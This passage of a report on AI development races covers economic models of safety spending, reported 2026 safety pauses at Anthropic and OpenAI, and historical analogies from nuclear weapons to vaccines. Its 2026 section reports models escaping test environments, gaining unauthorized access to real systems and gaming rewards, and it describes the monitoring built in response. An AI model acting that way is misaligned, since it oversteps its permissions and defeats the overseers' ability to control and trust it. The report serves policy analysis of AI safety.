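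In this model, a sufficiently large subsidy for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can spend a lot on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse. Support for the more careful developer usually helps if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, but it often hurts if the difference is modest. Jensen and colleagues based these conclusions on many numerical examples rather than proofs. People who support Anthropic because they consider it somewhat more careful than OpenAI can't assume that their support makes the race safer.

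### When regulation would help

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. Safe teams pay for their precautions and move more slowly. Unsafe teams risk a setback that wipes out all their gains but doesn't hurt anyone else.

A simplified version shows when a rule would help. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, so they always beat safe ones, and the prize is worth 1.5 times as much to them because they reach it sooner. Two teams that make the same choice split the prize, so two safe teams get 0.5 each. Two unsafe teams would get 0.75 each if nothing went wrong, so both would be better off safe if the chance of a setback were more than a third. But a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to choose either option will still choose unsafe development unless the chance of a setback is more than 78 percent.

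A rule requiring safety would make both teams better off between a third and 78 percent, but worse off below a third. Above 78 percent, a team unsure about its rival would choose safety anyway. According to Jensen and colleagues, later work by The Anh Han and others found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but that only taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation.

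These thresholds would be far too high for AI if the danger extends to everyone. A company that accepts a 20 percent chance of ruining itself may be making a reasonable bet with its owners' money. But if the bet puts the public at risk, a rule could be worthwhile even when the chance of disaster is 1 percent or less.

### Better safety methods can make racers bolder

If a technology becomes safer, competitors may use it more aggressively, which economists call risk compensation. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. Both states always use the most powerful version of the technology if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard may hold back, and above 20 percent the leader may too. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore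 increase the overall chance of disaster, but reducing it to nearly zero would make the race safer. At higher enmity, states already use the most powerful version more readily, so safety improvements are less likely to backfire.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a smaller effect among three competing companies. Like the single company in Gan's other model, they start with 50 percent of compute on capabilities research, 5 percent on safety and an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and nobody changed speed, the chance would fall to 63 percent. But the companies respond by raising capabilities research to 61 percent of compute, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Over a range of improvements in safety research, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit.

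Gan also models a rule requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. If the rule also set the pace that was best for the companies as a group, the same safety share would lower the chance to 4 percent. Without a limit on pace, the companies raise capabilities research to 75 percent of their compute, leaving nothing for customers. They lose no revenue by doing this because customers bring in none during the race in Gan's model. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less.

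These companies go so fast mostly because of the prize for winning. As a group, they would accept another month's delay if it reduced the total hazard by 0.25 percent. A company in the race would require a reduction of 8.3 percent, of which 7.5 points come from its fear of losing the prize. The rest comes from impatience and from ignoring the danger it adds to the other companies. However, Gan chose the strength of the prize's incentive so that the companies would race at 50 percent, and didn't measure it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize explains, on average, less than half of the difference in risk between racing and following a common rule.

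In the model, one cautious company can also lower the risk by acting alone. If one of the three nearly stops its capabilities research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop in risk is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if all three had to follow it. The result depends on the size of the prize, however. Gan finds that with a smaller prize, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

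### When rivals can see each other slow down

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once. Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia study firms that can watch each other and respond. In the first of their two papers, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each of two firms develops a technology until it decides to stop for good. Only further development is dangerous, so both firms can safely keep earning money from what they have already built.

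Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival stopped. The firm wants to continue as long as that month carries less than a 3 percent chance of ending everyone's profits. Once the risk exceeds the gain, each firm would rather stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at that point, because each knows that its rival will stop if it does.

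If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the one that stops first may lose too much before the other responds, and both may race until disaster. Low trust has the same effect, because a firm that thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops has little reason to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

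The second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is danger whenever the most capable system is ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they hold back once they are level, even without an agreement. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Holding back becomes harder if firms hide their newest systems for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices.

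This gives some support to the view that companies will act voluntarily as danger grows. Firms that care only about profit may still slow down if a disaster would end their profits. But they have to recognize the danger, and in the middle range they also have to expect each other to show restraint. Verified disclosures of how companies use their compute could help with the second condition, because a company could see within weeks that a rival had slowed down.

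### How well the assumptions fit AI

Most of these models treat safety as something that slows a developer down, but some safety work, such as teaching an AI to follow instructions, improves the product. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, this would mean a low or even negative θ. They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe. Competition encourages this kind of safety work, so it should push developers to cut corners mainly on safety work that customers won't pay for.

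*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. That fits a race in which the first very powerful AI determines the outcome, but fits badly if several companies have dangerous systems within a few months of each other. If three companies each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and their risks are independent, the chance that all three avoid one is 73 percent. If one company raises its chance to 99 percent, the combined chance rises only to 80 percent.

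When the loser's safety also affects the risk, each racer has less reason to invest in its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with full enmity and nobody knowing anyone's capability, both racers choose half as much safety when the winner and loser affect the risk equally as when only the winner does. This is the usual problem with public goods, where everyone benefits from what one party provides.

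*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues also assume a disaster hurts all the teams equally. Loss of control over a superintelligent system probably would hurt them all equally, but a smaller accident might mainly hurt the company responsible. That company would then have more reason to be careful. Its rivals would therefore be less inclined to hold back for fear of provoking that company.

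AI companies also release many models and earn money along the way. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the income from each round in proportion to their speed, so a team that slows down out of caution earns a smaller share each time. Repeated rounds also let companies reward or punish each other, which makes restraint possible in the work of Fudenberg and Koh.

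Perhaps the biggest difference between AI labor and what most of these models describe is how quickly companies can reassign it. In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once, and in Gan's, companies choose a constant share for capabilities research. A company that can reassign its AI workers in a day wouldn't need to commit to a large safety share at the start of the race, and it could respond as soon as it noticed a rival speeding up. How long it took to notice would then matter more than how long it took to respond. Chips are somewhat less flexible. In a filing that Gan cites, Anthropic warned that it could be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its computing needs change.

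The most recent models are also limited because they mostly don't let developers choose how much to spend on safety. Gan sets the safety share at 5 percent or imposes a different one. Fudenberg and Koh let safety knowledge advance at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also fixes the rate at which developers learn to make AI safe, and leaves their choice of safety investment to later work. These models can help predict how fast companies would go, but not how much AI labor they would give to alignment.

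### Where the models agree and why they differ

Racers who share the danger of a disaster generally accept more risk than they would choose together. They accept more risk the more they mind losing, and usually also when a small lead brings a large advantage. Devoting a larger share of resources to safety is therefore easier to sustain if coming second is still valuable. It would help if AI companies promised to share extraordinary profits with each other and if customers could easily switch to a later model.

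Other conclusions differ from model to model, usually because of a single assumption.

| Question | Conflicting answers | Assumption that makes the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a close race more dangerous? | Yes, for Armstrong and colleagues. Not always, for Stafford and colleagues | Whether a laggard can win by gambling before it catches up |
| Does information about rivals increase danger? | Often, for Armstrong and colleagues. Only in very decisive races, for Emery-Xu and colleagues | How much luck matters |
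| Does it help to see what rivals do? | Usually, for Fudenberg and Koh | Whether firms can respond by stopping |
| Does cheaper compute make a race safer? | Either answer is possible, for Jensen and colleagues | How much harder safety becomes as performance improves |
| Does better safety research slow racers down? | No, for Gan. It can, for Fudenberg and Koh | Whether it leaves less danger to avoid by waiting, or shortens the wait until a system is safe |

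The disagreement about safety research matters most for the plan to have AI do alignment research, because that plan aims to make the research much more productive. In Gan's model, companies offset at most about a third of the benefit, so the extra research is still well worth doing. Stafford and colleagues describe a danger from modest improvements, which make a powerful system seem just safe enough to use. If a company used AI labor to cut the risk of its next system from 21 to 16 percent, and then released it when it would otherwise have held it back, everyone could be worse off than if the company had done no alignment research.

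## Whether companies have paid more for safety as the stakes rose

As AI systems become more capable, a developer has more to lose from a disaster but also more to gain from winning the race. Higher stakes could therefore lead it to spend either more or less on safety. The companies' conduct in 2026 is an early test, because that year their systems began to do real damage and took over a large part of the companies' own research.

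### How rising stakes pull both ways

Suppose a developer could move some AI labor from capabilities research to alignment. This would reduce the risk of disaster if the developer won, but it would also make the developer less likely to win. The developer gains from the shift if

chance of winning × fall in disaster risk × loss from disaster > fall in chance of winning × prize.

For example, suppose the shift would reduce the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points and the developer's chance of winning by 10 points, to 40 percent. The developer then avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.008, times the harm from a disaster, and gives up 0.1 times the value of winning. It should make the shift only if a disaster would be at least 12.5 times as bad as winning would be good.

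A company that considered only its shareholders' money would refuse, because a disaster can't cost shareholders more than their whole investment, and the prize is probably worth more than that. But executives who consider their own lives, or everyone else's, could easily value the loss at far more than 12.5 times the prize.

As AI improves, the possible loss grows from a hacked company to perhaps the death of everyone. The prize grows too, and if both double, the developer's decision stays the same. Shifting a given share of AI labor to safety may also remove more risk than before, since there is more risk to remove and AI workers get better at removing it. But the shift may reduce the developer's lead by more, because a week of delay loses more progress when progress is faster. If METR is right that Anthropic had doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, a six-week delay in the autumn of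 2026 lost as much progress as twelve weeks at the old pace.

The formula assumes that a rival's win would be no more dangerous than the developer's own. If the developer thinks its rival's risk of disaster is 5 percentage points higher than its own, it also has to count the added danger of letting the rival win more often. To justify the shift, a disaster would then have to be about 33 times as bad as winning is good. If the difference is 8 points, no disaster would be bad enough.

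### A withdrawn promise and some early costs

Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 when it removed its commitment to stop developing models that outpaced its safety procedures. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, under the old policy Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

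Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, but a company can miss a goal more easily than it can break a promise to stop.

The change took no staff or chips away from safety work. But Anthropic had promised to make a sacrifice later, possibly a very large one, and it withdrew that promise as its models were getting closer to the point where it might have to keep it. Axios reported in July that, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds.

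Anthropic made some smaller sacrifices for safety in the first half of the year, before the summer's public incidents. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model in February. The model had begun writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version from before these habits developed and changed the tasks that had taught them.

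By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on some models' written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its production training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to complete, and restored them only after staff had fixed them.

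In the same month, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

These steps are decent evidence for the voluntary view, because Anthropic took them without a law or a public scandal. But most of the people it reassigned went temporarily to security rather than to alignment research. Repairing training tasks was closer to alignment work, though it probably also improved the product, since a model learns little that is useful from a broken task.

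In June, Anthropic offered to pause if others did too. Fortune (2026) reported that this would have required "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries to stop on the same terms.

### The July incidents and the pauses that followed

In July, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in afterward, attributed the behavior to the models pursuing a high score rather than any longer-term scheme. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on July 30 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems.

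Experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the hack, according to Fortune (2026). That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Assuming each chip costs $2 an hour, that amount would pay for about one to four and a half hours of using all the chips Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The pauses that followed probably cost much more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, the company had delayed releases over safety before, including GPT-4's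 by seven months, but had never paused training.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. When OpenAI restricted Astra-class models, it offset about 85 percent of the reduction by giving other models more chips, so it probably lost much less than two weeks of progress.

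OpenAI's new monitoring takes continuing computation and staff time. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and whenever Astra uses tools in any other work.

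According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, and OpenAI won't charge customers for the extra compute. At that rate, a fixed number of chips does about 17 percent less of the monitored work. If the overhead applied to all of a company's research, it would slow progress as much as a two-week pause every twelve weeks. The actual loss is smaller because the monitoring covers only some of the work, but it will grow as agents do more of the research.

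OpenAI also directed some of this effort toward alignment. It applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. While those environments were scarce, alignment researchers could therefore run some Astra experiments before capabilities researchers could. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute this involved.

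Altman told TIME that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. OpenAI stopped some training again in September after another model escaped from a test environment, which suggests that August's safeguards hadn't been enough. By October 23, OpenAI was resuming frontier training with stronger defenses, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

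Anthropic's response was less consistent. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. It had used the time to build a system that blocks escape attempts. Most of the training had resumed by the time it disclosed the pause.

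The incidents also led to some alignment research. To test whether flawed training tasks could cause this kind of behavior, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. If Anthropic is right that its spring repairs prevented worse incidents, those repairs were probably well worth a month's disruption. But its checks missed the problem that caused the July incidents, and Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

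Both companies paused after incidents, and much of the work went into containing and monitoring models. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pauses also gave the two companies a chance to compete on safety, though neither wanted to slow down enough to lose customers. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the slowdowns were a good first step but that companies needed predictable pacing that others could verify. The companies still seemed to him to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

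### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has to "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows Anthropic to give up profit for safety but doesn't require it to give up any particular amount.

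Anthropic's outside shareholders would have little formal power to object if it spent more on safety. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses a majority of the directors. Investors can still apply informal pressure. Some wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, though another considered the company's warnings credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

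Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic would unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants other pacing measures to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing, which mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

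A company selling shares has good legal reasons to warn about anything that could hurt its business, so a warning about falling behind doesn't mean the company has decided to race whatever the risks. Anthropic may also spend more on safety than it emphasizes to investors. Still, on Mowshowitz's reading, the filing is much clearer about the consequences of losing the race than about those of a disaster. The money at stake is also growing quickly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, about 45 percent more than in the previous quarter.

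### A delay without a new incident

About a month later, Anthropic did slow part of its work alone. In his essay of November 30, Amodei again called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require better alignment and security before starting, and would wait longer if necessary.

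According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He stressed that no incident had caused it. The delay is therefore better evidence for the voluntary view than the summer's pauses, although the summer's incidents had already given Anthropic a strong reason to be careful.

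Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It plans to move more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities team leads, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Olson roughly estimated that only a few hundred people work on safety at all the leading companies, so these moves could be a large increase in safety staff even if many of the people go to security. But the reported figures don't cover chips or AI labor.

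Anthropic's 14-day waiting period does affect AI labor. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait two weeks before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment teams may use the model during that time, so they will have better AI workers than the capabilities teams. They won't necessarily have more chips, and the capabilities teams can keep using the previous model. Amodei acknowledged that 14 days is far shorter than the wait of at least 60 days he wants the law to require, as Landymore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

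The pretraining delay looks like a smaller sacrifice when measured by how much it slows AI progress. Lifland estimates it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait slows progress more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress, because it then applies to every major new model. In that case, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

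One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be egregious and that someone inside the company would probably expose it. The evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to settle the question by comparing the company's earlier training plans with how it used its chips in December.

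Another reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop completely. He supposed that rapid development had an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic did it but 60 percent if anyone else did. With those numbers and the same 40 percent chance of winning as before, a shift that gave up 10 points of that chance would have to reduce Anthropic's own risk by more than 5 points to make the world safer. A complete stop would fail this test because a company that can't win gains nothing by making its own system safer. The argument is much weaker against short delays, which may barely reduce the chance of winning.

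### What the payments reveal

| Action in 2026 | Known cost | Timing | Where the effort went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February | None | Before the July incidents | No labor moved |
| Anthropic discards training, February | Three days of one run | Before, but after signs of cheating | Better training tasks |
| Anthropic's freeze and security drive, April | About a month without changes to training tasks, and the work of 150 product engineers | Before | Mostly security, with some alignment |
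| OpenAI's first pause, August | Two weeks of some training, with a larger run on hold | After | Containment, monitoring and some alignment |
| OpenAI's monitoring, expanded in August | About 20% extra on the inference it covers | After | Safeguards |
| Anthropic's pause, summer | Several weeks of its riskier training | After | Monitoring and some alignment research |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Not disclosed | After | Mostly containment |
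| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | At least six weeks, and more than 100 staff | No new incident | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced in November | Two weeks without the newest model for capabilities research | No new incident | First use of new models for safety teams |

Both companies did more for safety as the year went on, and by November Anthropic was acting without a new incident forcing it to. This somewhat supports the view that companies respond to danger. But much of the effort went to keeping current systems from escaping or being stolen. Both kinds of work are necessary, and better security also protects a company's lead, but they do much less to solve how to align a far more capable system.

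It is hard to infer from these actions how much a company would sacrifice to avoid a disaster, because the same announcement could come from a company willing to give up a great deal or from one that found a precaution requiring little delay. Suppose each week of lead is worth 3 points of Anthropic's chance of winning, and the November measures reduce its risk of disaster by 1 point. If the measures delay Anthropic by six weeks, it gives up 18 points. With a 40 percent chance of winning left, the delay makes sense only if a disaster would be at least 45 times as bad as winning is good. If Lifland is right that the delay is two or three days, Anthropic gives up about 1 point, and a disaster would have to be only about 2.7 times as bad as winning is good.

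A large and lasting shift of AI labor to alignment would be more revealing, because it would slow capabilities research for as long as it lasted. Neither company has published figures that would show such a shift. If Anthropic repeats its July measurement of safety's share of research compute, it should choose a week when pretraining is running again, because pausing a large run can raise that share even if safety work doesn't grow.

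## Whether competitors spent on safety in earlier technology races

AI companies had only begun to give up time for safety by late 2026, and nobody knows yet how their race will end. Earlier technology races have longer records. Five of them show what competitors spent on safety, how close their rivals were, who could make them invest in it, and whether they acted before or after an accident.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

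In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller was working with Robert Oppenheimer on designs for the first nuclear weapons. He noticed that an explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that released enough energy to fuse more nuclei, the reaction could spread around the world. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

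The scientists checked at once and concluded that a nuclear bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Even with assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, the losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains. They still recommended more work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

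This safety work came before any accident and took only some of the time of a few theorists, in a project that spent about $1.8 billion. There is no sign that it delayed the bomb. The scientists felt pressure because they believed they were in a close race with Germany, although the German program never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Giving up would not have removed the danger, since a German test would have carried the same risk of igniting the atmosphere.

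Nobody outside the project could check the calculation or stop the test. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the team with taking the danger seriously, but points out that secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe. He would have liked a separate team to analyze the problem, and another to argue against going ahead. In 1954, American weapon scientists left the contribution of one form of lithium out of a somewhat similar calculation, and the Castle Bravo test exploded with three times the predicted force.

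Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of that size meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. But according to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 report contains no estimate of the risk. The figure also leaves out the chance of a mistake. If the calculation had a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong, the risk was below Compton's limit only if the chance of ignition in that case was less than about 1 in 3,300.

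Because the answer was reassuring, the episode doesn't show whether the project would have stopped. Germany had surrendered by the first test, in July 1945, but the project had a new deadline. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and if the test had been postponed, he would have entered the talks without knowing whether the bomb worked, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). Hours before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world.

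### Safety devices on nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the US military wanted weapons it could use within minutes of a Soviet attack, but a safety device that prevented an accidental explosion might also prevent a deliberate one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first.

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. As they fell, one went through most of its arming steps. According to reports published by the National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, it failed to explode because one switch was set to "safe". A modification to make this type of bomb safer already existed, but the Air Force hadn't installed it. After the crash, the military took bombs of this type off alert until they had been modified.

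Some safety improvements were made without an accident prompting them. In 1959 the Air Force began adding a second switch to its bombers, so that one person could no longer release a bomb alone. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, as recorded in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The locks were meant to prevent unauthorized use, which had worried members of Congress who visited bases in Europe, and Congress provided an extra $23 million. Many officers resented the locks. Later, a safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a Polaris missile without authority, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

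It took much longer to make older bombs safe in fires and crashes. By 1972 engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, had worked out how. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the government recommending that it retire or refit seven types of weapon. Some of his colleagues had opposed the idea because it implied that Sandia had made mistakes and because it would take money from new designs. William Stevens, a Sandia safety official whose history of the period was published by the National Security Archive, described the government's response as "mostly delaying actions".

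New weapons got the safer design within a few years, but some older ones stayed on alert until 1990. That year, after Senator John Glenn took up the issue and the Washington Post reported it, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned loading one suspect type of missile on alert bombers in peacetime. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) told Congress in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* that the weapons at issue could scatter dangerous amounts of plutonium or even produce a nuclear explosion. By then, sixteen years had passed since Fowler's letter, and readiness mattered less because the Cold War was ending.

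Officials who delayed could cite the weapons' nuclear safety record, which the weapons physicist Ray Kidder called "perfect" in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* because there had been no accidental nuclear explosion in 45 years. That record is evidence against the most alarming estimates, but Goldsboro came close, and good luck would have produced the same record. Retiring old weapons, which the end of the Cold War made easier, later resolved many of the remaining concerns, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

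### The Moon race

On January 27, 1967, a fire killed three astronauts inside the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained a lot of flammable material, and NASA had filled it with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. The hatch opened inward, so the crew couldn't open it against the rising pressure. NASA's review board found that nobody had classified the test as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

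After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than twenty months, about a fifth of the time between Kennedy's call for a Moon landing and the landing itself. Engineers replaced flammable materials, designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, and added nitrogen to the cabin's oxygen for time on the launch pad. But NASA kept launching Apollo spacecraft without crews, so it lost much less than twenty months of progress. Companies similarly stopped some training but continued other research during the AI pauses of 2026.

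The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 less than three months after the fire. All three attempts to test the spacecraft without a crew had gone badly wrong, but Soviet leaders wanted a success in space after two years without a crewed flight. Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes failed on his return. The Soviet program then waited eighteen months before sending up another crew. The two rivals paused for most of the same period, though they had no agreement to do so and NASA had stopped without knowing that the Soviet program would too.

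No outside regulator could have stopped either flight program from taking these risks. NASA largely investigated itself after the fire, but Congress held public hearings, controlled NASA's budget and created a safety panel to advise the agency. The Soviet program faced no such public scrutiny.

NASA fixed what caused the fire but didn't become cautious about everything else, and the race continued to affect its decisions. In December 1968, NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first Saturn V rocket to carry people, although the previous Saturn V had suffered engine failures. NASA chose this flight mainly because the lunar lander wasn't ready for the one it had planned, but intelligence reports that cosmonauts might fly around the Moon first made the new plan more attractive.

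### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with engines that used much less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and put new engines on the 737, whose basic design dated from the 1960s. The first 737 MAX entered service in May 2017, about sixteen months after the first A320neo.

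The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed that training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software, which it left out of the pilots' manual.

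False sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. Congressional investigators blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, pressure on costs and schedules, and grossly insufficient oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification on its behalf. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

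After the second crash, regulators worldwide grounded the MAX, with the FAA among the last. The US grounding lasted twenty months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, enough to cover the Southwest discount on 20,000 planes, several times as many as Boeing had sold. Boeing had an enormous financial stake in safety, as a developer should on the voluntary view, but its managers weighed visible expense and delay against a danger they had underestimated.

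The FAA had the legal power to demand a safer design from the start. It failed to use that power because it depended on Boeing for much of its information, and Boeing didn't tell it everything. An AI regulator that relied on companies to classify their own research and test their own models could fail for the same reason.

### COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccine makers were in a very close race in 2020. The US authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later. Both companies had first completed final-stage, placebo-controlled trials, Pfizer's with about 43,500 participants and Moderna's with about 30,400.

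The Pfizer trial began in late July and took up roughly 40 percent of the eleven months between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and US authorization. Not all of that time was due to safety testing, since a company also needs a trial to find out whether its vaccine works. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted about two months of follow-up on at least half the participants, which made authorization before the US election in November practically impossible, despite pressure from the White House.

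On September 8, nine competing companies pledged not to seek approval until a large trial had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. AstraZeneca, one of the nine, had just paused its trials because a single participant had become seriously ill, and its US trial didn't restart for nearly seven weeks. The pledge probably added little to the companies' obligations, because the FDA already required the trials. It helped them resist political pressure together and reassured customers who might have refused a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed.

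Russia had approved Sputnik V on August 11 after testing it on only 76 people. A side effect that affects one person in a hundred has about a 47 percent chance of not appearing in a group that small. In Pfizer's trial, where about 21,700 people received the vaccine, a side effect affecting one person in 5,000 had about a 1 percent chance of not appearing.
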